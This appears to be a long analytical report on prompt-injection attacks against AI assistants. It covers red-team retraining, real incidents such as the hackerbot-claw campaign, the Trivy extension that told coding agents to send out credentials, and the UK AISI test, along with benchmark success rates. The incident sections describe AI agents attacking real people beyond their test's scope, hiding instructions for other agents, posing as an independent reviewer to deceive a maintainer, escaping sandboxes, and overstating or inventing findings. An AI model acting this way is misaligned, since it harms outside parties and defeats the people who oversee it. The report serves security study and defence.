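Retraining can also make an agent less useful. An agent that stops work whenever it sees something odd is hard to mislead, but it would also fail to write the out-of-office reply. He and colleagues explain that if a model receives a single score for a whole task, the score doesn't show which step went wrong, so the model may learn to give up early. PIPETTE therefore gives feedback on smaller pieces of the model's output. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before retraining. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's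 normal capabilities didn't suffer either.

A new version of a model may also be easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. When Franco tried the same two methods on two Anthropic models, they succeeded in 2.7% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 and 8.2% on its successor, Fable 5.1. He used a newer model as the attacker in the second test, which may explain part of the increase. Even so, a developer can't assume that resistance carries over and has to test each version.

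The model behind Atlas runs on OpenAI's servers, so a retrained version can protect every user without the delays that hold up many software patches. Unlike an open-source patch, the new version doesn't show attackers what changed. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers have to replace it themselves. But because Atlas users share one model, an attack that works on one user's assistant is likely to work on many others until the next update.

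### The developer's advantages and the outsider's

OpenAI hopes to stay ahead of outside attackers because it has access to its models' internals, knows its own defenses and has a lot of computing power. Recent experiments give a rough idea of how much each advantage helps.

Knowing how a defense works helps an attacker, but an attacker can do well without that knowledge. Nasr and colleagues used a search program to attack MELON, a defense that relies on a secret check. The program succeeded in 76% of scenarios with no information about the defense, and in 95% with full knowledge of how it worked. Hiding the agent's reasoning doesn't stop a strong attacker either. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Gemini 4 Argon couldn't see its target's reasoning, but about a third of its attacks still worked on the most robust model at the full query limit.

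Few outsiders could pay for a training run like GPT-Red's, but an outsider may need only one attack on one product, whereas OpenAI needs an attacker that can test many products and tasks. Franco's attackers were open-weight models running on local machines. They failed on most harmful requests, but when they succeeded, they usually did so within one or two revisions.

The developer also has the advantage of seeing how its service is used. An outsider who practices on that service risks revealing the attack, and OpenAI says it adds the techniques it observes to its training. Practicing on a downloaded model avoids this risk, but the attack may then fail on the real target.

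The outsider can choose what to attack and when. The target might be a less well-defended assistant, a user whose assistant has unusually broad access, or a feature released last week that the developer's attacker has barely tested. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images or unfold over several messages. It also usually changes only one item that the agent reads, while a real attacker could plant text in several. An outsider who wants the employee's mail needs only one attempt to succeed, so the developer has to stop every one.

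In fuzzing, a defender who searches first can find and fix the easy flaws, so that each new one takes an attacker more effort to find. This works because a repaired flaw normally stays repaired. Prompt injection is much less certain to work this way, since each retrained model may have new weak points and the search has to start again whenever the model changes. New kinds of attack are also still appearing. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that in September, about ten weeks after publishing GPT-5.6's results, OpenAI disclosed attacks that agents copied into their own emails and files, where other agents could pick them up. OpenAI had seen this only in simulation and plans to train future models against it.

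## What attacks by AI systems have been recorded on the open internet?

OpenAI's automated attackers look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own products. In a few public cases, however, an AI system attacked people and organizations that had never agreed to a test. Most of these attacks targeted ordinary computer systems. The attacker also tried to mislead other people's AI assistants in only two of the cases below.

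| Case | Who directed the AI | Main targets | Attacks on AI assistants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 organizations | None reported |
| hackerbot-claw, February and March 2026 | Probably a person | Open-source software projects | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute test, July 2026 | Nobody | An open-source developer | Yes |
| Four tests of Claude models, disclosed July to September 2026 | Nobody | Outside organizations' systems | None reported |
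| OpenAI agents, 2026 | Nobody | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | None reported |

"Nobody" in the table means that testers or developers were running an AI agent and it went beyond what they intended. The table leaves out the phishing emails Barracuda analyzed, which contained hidden text meant for the recipient's AI assistant, because nothing indicates that an AI system wrote or sent them.

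### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in this campaign, but people still made the important decisions, so the estimate doesn't mean that Claude could have run the campaign alone. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

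The percentage comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't verify it without the company's records of the group's activity. The uncertainty matters most for predicting how many such campaigns one group could run. If a person has to check every important result, a group that adds more AI agents will eventually need more people.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

GitHub is a site where programmers share and edit code. An outsider can propose a change to a project there by submitting a pull request, which the project's maintainers review. Many projects run automatic checks on a pull request before anyone reads it. If a check runs the outsider's code with the project's own permissions, the outsider can use the check to run commands or steal access keys.

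Security specialists had warned about this mistake for years. BoostSecurity Labs' *MegaGame10418* reports that the company's scanner found it in Trivy, a widely used security tool from Aqua Security, in November 2025. Three months later, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began looking for projects with the same mistake. Its profile described an "autonomous security research agent" that ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

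Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, who work at the monitoring company Datadog, report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that the account opened 16 pull requests and two issues (bug reports or requests) between February 27 and March 2, 2026. Its targets included projects from Microsoft, Aqua Security and Datadog. The number of successful break-ins is less clear. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, variously gives it as at least four, five and at least six of seven targets. Some cases are hard to classify because the attacker's command started and then failed, or because the only sign that it ran was an unexplained delay.

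Datadog uses a language model to screen incoming code changes. The system raised an alert 33 seconds after the first malicious pull request opened, but by then the attacker's command had already run and failed. A second pull request arrived 18 minutes later, and its command took effect within 15 seconds.

The attacker used this access to add a harmless change on a separate branch, a parallel copy of the code. Company-wide rules kept the attacker from altering the main code or the releases, and the automatic check held no critical secrets for it to steal. Datadog installed a fix about 11 hours after the first attempt. The permission limits contained the damage, while the AI screening was fast enough to help people respond.

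### How the targeted assistants responded

Two of the projects used Claude for routine tasks, and hackerbot-claw tried prompt injection on both. At ambient-code, Claude reviewed pull requests. The attacker replaced the project's standing instructions for Claude with instructions to deface a file, save unauthorized changes and post a false approval. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Claude recognized the attack within 82 seconds and warned the maintainers. About 12 minutes later the attacker tried again, presenting the instructions as ordinary project policy, and Claude refused those too.

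At Datadog, Claude sorted incoming issues and assigned them to teams. Two issues contained instructions to label every open issue in the project or to change the file that lists who is responsible for which code. The attacker knew some of Claude's standing instructions and told it to ignore them. Claude identified both attempts and continued sorting issues.

All four injections failed against assistants that were doing real work for their owners. This is encouraging, but the attacker gave up after only two attempts on each assistant, whereas the automated attackers in the previous section's experiments revised their attacks over tens or hundreds of tries.

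Sharma's conclusion that Claude's detection of prompt injection was the only defense that held is too strong, because Datadog's permission limits also held. At ambient-code, the assistant also had no permission to change files, so it could not have carried out the vandalism even if the attacker had misled it completely. It could still have posted the false approval, because its job required permission to comment.

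### The Trivy break-in

The worst damage was at Trivy, where someone stole an access token, deleted years of releases and replaced the project's public code with an empty repository. The attacker also published a tampered version of Trivy's extension for code editors. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, the official US record, confirms that the extension contained code meant to make AI coding agents on a developer's computer collect and send out sensitive information.

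Cohen found that the extension tried to start five coding agents, including Claude, Codex and Gemini, with their permission checks turned off. It then falsely told them that sending out the developer's credentials was a legal duty. Because the extension started the agents itself, the malicious request appeared to come from the developer, unlike an injection hidden in a web page or an email. An agent that ignored every instruction in a stranger's text might therefore still have obeyed.

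Robert reports in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* that the tampered extension was available for about 34 hours. Nobody has published the number of installations. A second version was meant to post stolen data in a repository under the developer's account. Cohen found no such public repositories, though the data could have been sent out another way.

The timing makes it uncertain whether hackerbot-claw did all of this, though many reports blame it. Cohen places the main break-in within 45 minutes on February 28. But the Trivy maintainers' audit logs, which Robert relays, show that a different account triggered the flaw shortly after midnight on February 27 and that someone was using the stolen token by noon. The first tampered extension appeared that day too. The logs show hackerbot-claw's own pull request about 15 hours after the token's first misuse, and the mass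 deletion on March 1.

A Trivy maintainer thinks the two accounts were "likely the same attacker", based on matching traces in the logs. BoostSecurity Labs found that the earlier account had tried a similar attack on another repository a month before, and describes its method as effective but not innovative. A person could have used that method with existing tools. The evidence of an AI attacker is therefore weakest for the most harmful part of the campaign.

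Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the team replaced Trivy's credentials on March 1, after the break-in, but missed some. On March 19 an attacker used the remaining access to publish a malicious release of Trivy. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a companion tool, so that other companies' automatic checks ran code that stole their credentials. Aqua took about three hours to contain the second attack. The company treats the February and March events as one operation and does not attribute any part of it to an AI system.

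### How autonomous was hackerbot-claw?

Early reports treated the attacker's description of itself as fact. In an advisory for open-source maintainers, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, Robinson (2026) called the attacks an "autonomous attack campaign", and Sharma wrote that no human attacker was at work. BoostSecurity Labs says the attacker used OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to find and attack targets.

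Cohen, of Pillar Security, examined the account's activity in more detail. The account uploaded its first change 11 seconds after copying one project, and it sent a series of test requests about a minute apart. This timing shows that the activity was automated, but an ordinary script can work this fast too, and Cohen thinks the attacker had prepared the first changes in advance.

Other traces suggest that a person was involved. An automatic job updated the account's profile page, but someone started it by hand in 10 of 69 recorded runs. Those manual starts fell into four sessions at similar times of day. Shortly after the activity at Trivy, the updates slowed from every 30 minutes to every five hours, which made the account less conspicuous. The targets were also well chosen, since each had a particular weakness and most were prominent.

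Cohen calls autonomous operation "highly likely" in the summary, but concludes in the detailed assessment that a human operator used a language model to carry out the attacks. The detailed assessment fits the evidence better. A person probably chose the targets and decided when to escalate, while the model wrote the attacks and revised them quickly. The only source for the model's name is the attacker's own profile.

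If that reading is right, hackerbot-claw resembles the 2025 espionage campaign more than it resembles an AI system acting by itself. For small projects, the difference from that campaign is that the operator may have been one person. The account reached nine repositories in four days, and each maintainer had to respond separately.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026 an AI system chose its own targets while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people or organizations outside the exercise.

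AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs influenced one another, so the 21% figure is not the probability that Mythos 5 attacks strangers. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, with directions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and followed them.

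In the main attack, a Mythos 5 agent searching the internet for clues found a real developer whose email address used a domain name that also appeared in the test network's records. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains that the agent wrongly inferred from this that infecting the developer's projects would give it control of its target in the exercise. It then submitted a pull request containing malware to one of those projects, myNetwork.

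The agent needed a person to accept its pull request, so it sent emails under invented names, along with five file transfers. Two of the transfers contained malicious code and the other three urged the maintainer to accept the pull request, according to Socket's *UK Cyber Test*. AISI couldn't establish whether anyone opened them.

The agent also targeted other people's AI coding tools. In another of the developer's projects, myPhotos, it posted an issue with hidden instructions addressed to Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The instructions were invisible to a person viewing the page but not to a coding agent reading the issue through GitHub's API. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows another attempt, a fake bot message telling the next AI agent to read it that the pull request was already approved. No assistant is known to have acted on either message.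 The incident is evidence that an AI agent will try to mislead other agents without being told to, but it reveals little about how well such attempts work.

### The people who stopped it

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed that the myNetwork pull request contained malware and warned the maintainer publicly. The agent altered the code to look harmless and argued with him. It then commented from a second GitHub account, posing as an independent user who had reviewed the change and found it safe. The agent's recorded reasoning shows that it timed this comment so that the two accounts would not look coordinated.

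Demir did not realize he was arguing with an AI system, and the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He checked it by running the code in an isolated environment and using Claude to help analyze it. The test briefly let the agent run commands there, but the agent did not escape or obtain credentials. His original conclusion was correct, and the maintainer rejected the pull request. Demir also found the hidden instructions in myPhotos while investigating.

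AISI's security team noticed the activity separately on July 28, after three days of unsanctioned actions. It saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

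A maintainer working alone might not have had Demir's warning. Agreement between two apparently independent reviewers would normally be a reason to trust a change, but an AI agent can create the second reviewer in minutes. The employee's assistant could be fooled in the same way if it treated a second email as confirmation of a suspicious first one.

### What the test conditions explain

AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking, which is common when testers want to measure the most a model can do. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and no system monitored their actions in real time. Willison was not surprised that agents attacked real targets under these conditions.

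In some runs, agents working on the harder of the two challenges received the instructions for the easier one by mistake, and wrongly concluded that they could not succeed without leaving the exercise. This mistake contributed to the agents' behavior but can't fully explain it, because AISI saw similar behavior in runs with the correct instructions.

The agents may also have believed that the people were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recreating the exercise in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

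This weakens the claim that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake about where it was. It also makes an AI system's written reasoning less useful for monitoring, because a statement that a target is fictional may be an excuse for the attack rather than its cause. But the experiments took place in simulations, so they can't show what the model thought was real in July.

AISI said in August that it planned for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to do an independent review, but METR does not appear to have published one by early December. The two detailed investigations so far come from the institute that ran the test and the company that built the model.

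AISI (2026) reported in October that it had strengthened its sandboxing and monitoring, and open internet access is no longer standard in its hacking tests. The public can't use Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in the configurations that AISI tested, so an ordinary user's assistant would not have had the same freedom. In August, AISI saw no clear sign of similar behavior outside tests.

### Other tests that reached real systems

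Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same partner company. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They had more reason to think their targets were fictional than the agents in AISI's test, which AISI had deliberately connected to the internet.

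OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face. SC Media reports that they exploited flaws in their sandbox, which the agents in AISI's test never did. TechSpot, apparently describing the same case, reports that the attack lasted over four days and that the agents also broke into accounts on four other services.

Anthropic did not find all of its own cases in its first search. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on July 30, but the search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

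Few people who run AI agents keep records on that scale, and criminals have no reason to publish theirs, so the small number of known cases isn't a reliable measure of how often AI systems attack assistants. An employee who receives a malicious email usually can't tell whether a person or an AI system wrote it, and if her assistant ignores it, she may never know it arrived.

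## How often do attacks on current assistants succeed?

Few real attacks become public, so the best figures on how often they succeed come from tests. Developers report many of these tests in system cards, which describe how they examined a new model. The figures vary widely even for a single model. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives success rates for prompt injection of 0%, 0.2%, 2.0%, 3.7% and 32.5%. All five can be right because they measure different things in different products, and only some of the tests included safeguards.

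### Three ways to count

Suppose a tester writes 40 scenarios. In one, an assistant sorts a mailbox while an attacker tries to make it forward a confidential file. The attacker gets 200 attempts at each scenario, or 8,000 in all. The tester can report the result in three ways:

- Success per attempt is the share of the 8,000 attempts that worked.
- Success per scenario is the share of the 40 scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.
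- Success within k attempts is the chance that an attacker who makes k attempts at a scenario succeeds at least once.

Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a coding agent in 40 scenarios, with 200 attack attempts in each. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded (0.56%), but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). A per-scenario success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts per scenario.

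The first measure determines the third if attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chance that the next succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The 2.0% figure for Opus 5 is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. It comes from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. Solving 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.02 gives a p of about 0.13% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 74% chance of succeeding at least once.

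### Why the formula predicts too many successes

Real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports a test from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The test covered computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary programs through the screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 79% within eight attempts and 99% within 24. The measured figure was only 78.6% after 200 attempts.

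That percentage matches 11 of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic used 14 scenarios in its later computer-use test. If the February test was the same size, all 200 attempts failed in three scenarios, while attacks succeeded quickly in others. The figure with safeguards, 57.1%, matches eight of 14 scenarios.

The same gap appears in newer results. The table compares measured rates with the rates the formula predicts from the success rate per attempt.

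| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

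Opus 5's computer-use result shows most clearly how an average can obscure differences between scenarios. The 0.54% attack success rate corresponds to 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. In that scenario, about one attempt in 13 worked.

When scenarios differ in difficulty, applying the formula to an average overestimates how much repetition helps, because the extra attempts at the hard scenarios mostly fail. The 74% figure for 1,000 attempts on Opus 5 is therefore roughly an upper limit for an attacker who keeps making attempts of the same quality. The true figure could be barely above 2% if no number of attempts would succeed in the scenarios where 15 failed. The benchmark can't settle this because it contains only about 40 attacks per scenario (1,130 attacks for 28 scenarios).

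The ceiling doesn't apply to an attacker that learns, since its later attempts are better than its earlier ones. If an attacker also concentrates on a kind of task the employee's assistant is weak at, the average attack success rate over all tasks will understate her risk.

### Coding, computer use and the browser

Anthropic tested four of its models on coding, computer use and browser use. The table gives the attack success rate per attempt, first without safeguards and then with them. All tests used extended thinking, a setting in which the model writes out its reasoning before acting. The safeguards for coding and computer use were probes, which flag suspicious content before the model acts on it. The browser safeguard was auto mode, which adds a check on the agent's actions.

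| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, then 2.09% | 7.14%, then 5.11% | 31.5%, then 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, then 0.18% | 0.54%, then 0.25% | 3.70%, then 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, then 0.09% | 2.25%, then 1.46% | 0.93%, then 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, then 0.41% | 0.82%, then 0.46% | 29.7%, then 0% |

Without safeguards, attack success rates against Opus 5 were between an eighth and a thirteenth of those against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In the browser, attackers with ten attempts per scenario succeeded in 81 of 129 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in 11 against Opus 5.

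A good result on one kind of work doesn't guarantee a good result on another. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported the best score yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. But in the browser test without safeguards, attackers broke 71 of the 129 scenarios against Mythos 5 and only nine against Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 at computer use. Mythos 5's stronger hacking skills did not make it harder to mislead in a browser.

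Extended thinking also had inconsistent effects. Switching it off raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding, but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser. A company that changes this setting to save money or time may become more or less vulnerable to attack, and it is hard to predict which without testing.

Small differences in the table could be chance. Attackers succeeded in 11 of 40 coding scenarios against Mythos 5 with probes switched on, up from eight without them, although the success rate per attempt fell slightly. The probes filter incoming content, which is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, so a difference of three scenarios in 40 is probably too small to rank two models.

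For the coding results, Anthropic tested the new models with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had practiced on these scenarios against earlier models. Shade had not trained on Opus 5, and an attacker that had might have done better.

Connectors are harder to assess because OpenAI no longer publishes its separate test of prompt injection through them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company dropped this test, along with another on search and function calls, because recent models' scores were too close to perfect to show any difference. Those scores are weak evidence that connectors are safe, since an attacker isn't limited to the attacks in an old test.

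### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI tests for direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and indirect injections, in which the attacker's instructions arrive in something the agent reads, such as an email. Someone trying to turn the employee's assistant against her needs an indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) noted that GPT-5.6 resisted direct attacks better than attacks that came through tools and outside content.

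OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones. The indirect figure was up from 96.23%, presumably for GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor that the card compares with Astra throughout. The success rate of indirect attacks therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21% per attempt, about one-eighteenth of the earlier rate.

Gray Swan's test of the same two models showed a smaller improvement. The chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. If the attempts were independent, the chance per attempt fell from about 2.1% to 0.6%. The tests differ in several ways, including one that favors Astra in the internal test, which uses attacks from GPT-Red, the kind of attacker OpenAI trained Astra to resist. Gray Swan's attacks came from people competing to mislead a range of companies' models, so its result is probably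 the better guide to how Astra would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

How well a model resists attacks can depend heavily on the situation. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted about 96% of attacks in one OpenAI test but did much worse in another. In the second test, OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task and left a simulated message board where the agent could find it. Messages on the board encouraged the agent to disclose private information, promise favors or approve access that nobody had authorized. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs. Astra read and interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behavior, so the 52% figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

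Attack success rates also depend on the version of the model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the October result for Astra's sibling model. If the two figures come from the same test, an indirect attack was about 14 times as likely to succeed against GPT-6 Sol as against Astra. A user who knows only that an assistant runs on "GPT-6" can't tell which rate applies.

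The evidence on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is less direct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports OpenAI's disclosure that resistance to jailbreaking had worsened in some respects, so the company adjusted what the models refuse. Jailbreaking is a different attack, so this doesn't show that GPT-6.2 is easier to mislead through an email.

The new model also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects this to make evaluations more misleading over time. In a prompt injection test, a model may be more careful with an obviously artificial mailbox than it would be with the employee's real one. Correcting a published success rate for this would require knowing how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

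### Tests by outsiders

Gray Swan's benchmark comes closest to a shared yardstick. Its scenarios cover coding, computer use and other tools, and the attacker's goals are serious and hard to reverse, such as stealing private data, deleting files or moving money. In the version that Anthropic used, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts against these models at the following rates:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
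| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Anthropic's test setup probably didn't create this large gap, because the company tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models as publicly available, possibly with safeguards.

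The ranking changes in another benchmark. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* starts from long professional tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, and adds attacks modeled on ones that the company's researchers have found in real products. The attacker may want to steal data, install ransomware or change a system without permission. These are some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Attack success | Margin |
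| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Google's two Gemini 4 models took the top two places, but the margins of error are wide compared with the gaps between adjacent models. The published percentages all fit 210 trials per model, so Carbon's 2.4% would be five successful attacks. The results support a difference between Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, but they can't reliably separate Fable 5.2 from GPT-6 Astra.

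PromptArmor's attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 10.0% of cases within five attempts, compared with 2.0% within 15 attempts for Gray Swan's. PromptArmor's attacks may be better, or its longer tasks may give an attack more chances to work. PromptArmor also sells security services and advertises the benchmark for its high success rates, so it has reasons to select attacks that work. The 10.0% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Opus 5 would follow a typical malicious email, but it is good evidence that attacks can succeed more often than Gray Swan's did.

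Attacks succeeded in 50.0% of cases against Moonshot's newer open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and in 31.4% against its older one, Kimi K3. The margins of error don't overlap. A person who runs an assistant on a downloaded model can't assume that upgrading will make it safer, and may have none of the safeguards that a large provider adds.

In the agent-swarm study from November 2026, about a third of attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded at the full query limit, compared with 4.3% in the test discussed above. The two tests used different tasks, but much of the difference probably comes from the swarm's freedom to keep searching for an attack that works.

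### Why fixed tests make assistants look safer

A fixed test contains attacks collected before testing begins. It takes few resources to repeat and gives every model the same challenge, but it quickly becomes outdated. Developers learn which attacks work and train models against them or similar ones, so scores rise even if a new kind of attack would still succeed.

In February, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. In July, Anthropic reported that attacks had succeeded in 38 of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 4.8, a later model in the same series, when extended thinking and safeguards were off. A stronger attacker or harder scenarios are more likely explanations for the difference than a weaker model. The 0% success rate in February was accurate for that test but was little help in predicting how attacks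 would fare a few months later.

Anthropic acknowledges that fixed collections of attacks can create a false sense of security. It retired one outside benchmark because its models were at or near the maximum score, and replaced it with Gray Swan's newer one, which is also a fixed collection. The newer benchmark's attacks worked on several models, which makes them useful for comparison, but none came from a person or program studying Opus 5. A live contest against Opus 5 would help fill this gap, and Anthropic was still setting one up when it published the card.

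Developers' adaptive tests may be harsher than real attacks. Anthropic points out that its test attackers practice on the exact scenarios and get many attempts, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with each try. This argument is fair when the target is one employee, but weaker when the attacker doesn't care whose data is stolen, because one malicious web page can reach every assistant that reads it.

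In Gray Swan's test, a single attack attempt on Opus 5 had a 0.2% chance of success. At that rate, if 10,000 people's assistants were each attacked once, an average of 20 would follow the attack. The average would be the same whether or not the successes were independent, but the assistants share a model, so most attacks might mislead none of them while an occasional one misleads hundreds.

### Why developers' numbers are hard to compare

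Anthropic and OpenAI used the same benchmark, but their results shouldn't be compared directly. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan and measured a 20.0% success rate within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks, including newer ones from April, and measured 27.0% against the same model. The seven-point difference comes from the choice of attacks or from the way each company ran the model. The rates of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra therefore don't show that Astra is four times as easy to mislead, although Opus 5 may well be more robust on this benchmark.

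Another difference is that Astra's 8.5% was measured with safeguards and Opus 5's 2.0% without them. Anthropic excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison because the benchmark included attacks that contestants had developed specifically against that model.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. When Anthropic launched its Chrome extension more widely, it measured progress with an internal attacker that tried and combined known techniques. The July 2026 browser test used attacks from professional red teamers in 129 new environments. A difference between the old and new percentages could therefore reflect changes in the model, the test, or both.

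A useful comparison would test every product on the same scenarios, with the same number of attempts and the safeguards its customers have. It would also let the attacker practice on each product. Gray Swan and PromptArmor each meet some of these conditions, but they mostly test the model in a standard setting rather than the complete assistant a company sells.

### What a zero in 129 scenarios can show

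In the browser with auto mode, attackers made ten attempts against Opus 5 in each of 129 scenarios and never succeeded. The Decoder called this "a big deal", given that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

This result is strong because the environments were new to the model and a program checked whether each attack had worked. Anthropic also chose the scenarios so that the agent always saw the attack, which real attackers can't count on. The same attacks had succeeded in 81 scenarios against Opus 4.8 without safeguards.

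Auto mode accounts for much of this result. When Anthropic turned it on, the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded fell from 71 to zero for Mythos 5 and from 81 to one for Opus 4.8. With auto mode on, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differed by only one successful attempt in 1,290. Opus 5's zero successful attacks are therefore better evidence that the safeguards work than that the new model is more resistant.

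Anthropic tested Claude Cowork with no safeguards and with its strongest set of safeguards, but many users have a configuration between the two. Cowork always uses probes, and auto mode is optional. Neither figure therefore measures the risk for someone who uses Cowork with probes alone.

A result of no successes could also be due to chance. If attackers could break 1% of all scenarios like these, a sample of 129 would still contain no successes about 27% of the time. At 2.3%, that would happen about 5% of the time. The test therefore rules out, at the usual 95% confidence level, success rates above roughly 2.3% of scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Counting all 1,290 attempts separately would reduce that upper limit, but only by treating repeated attempts at one scenario as independent.

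More attempts might also have found a successful attack. In the coding test with probes, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in four of 40 scenarios with 200 attempts at each, and about 14 of the 8,000 attempts worked. At that rate, ten attempts at each scenario would have produced, on average, less than one success across all 40, so a tester could easily have seen zero there too.

The 2.3% limit also assumes that the 129 scenarios are a random sample of what an assistant will face. But one company selected them, and attackers don't choose at random. Anthropic calls the test adaptive but doesn't specify whether the red teamers could revise their attacks after seeing how auto mode responded. If they couldn't, the result shows that auto mode stops attacks written for other targets, which is useful but easier than stopping attacks revised to beat it.

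These limits apply even more to small samples from the open internet. All four of hackerbot-claw's injections against real assistants failed, but four failures in a row would happen one time in 16 even if half of such attacks worked.

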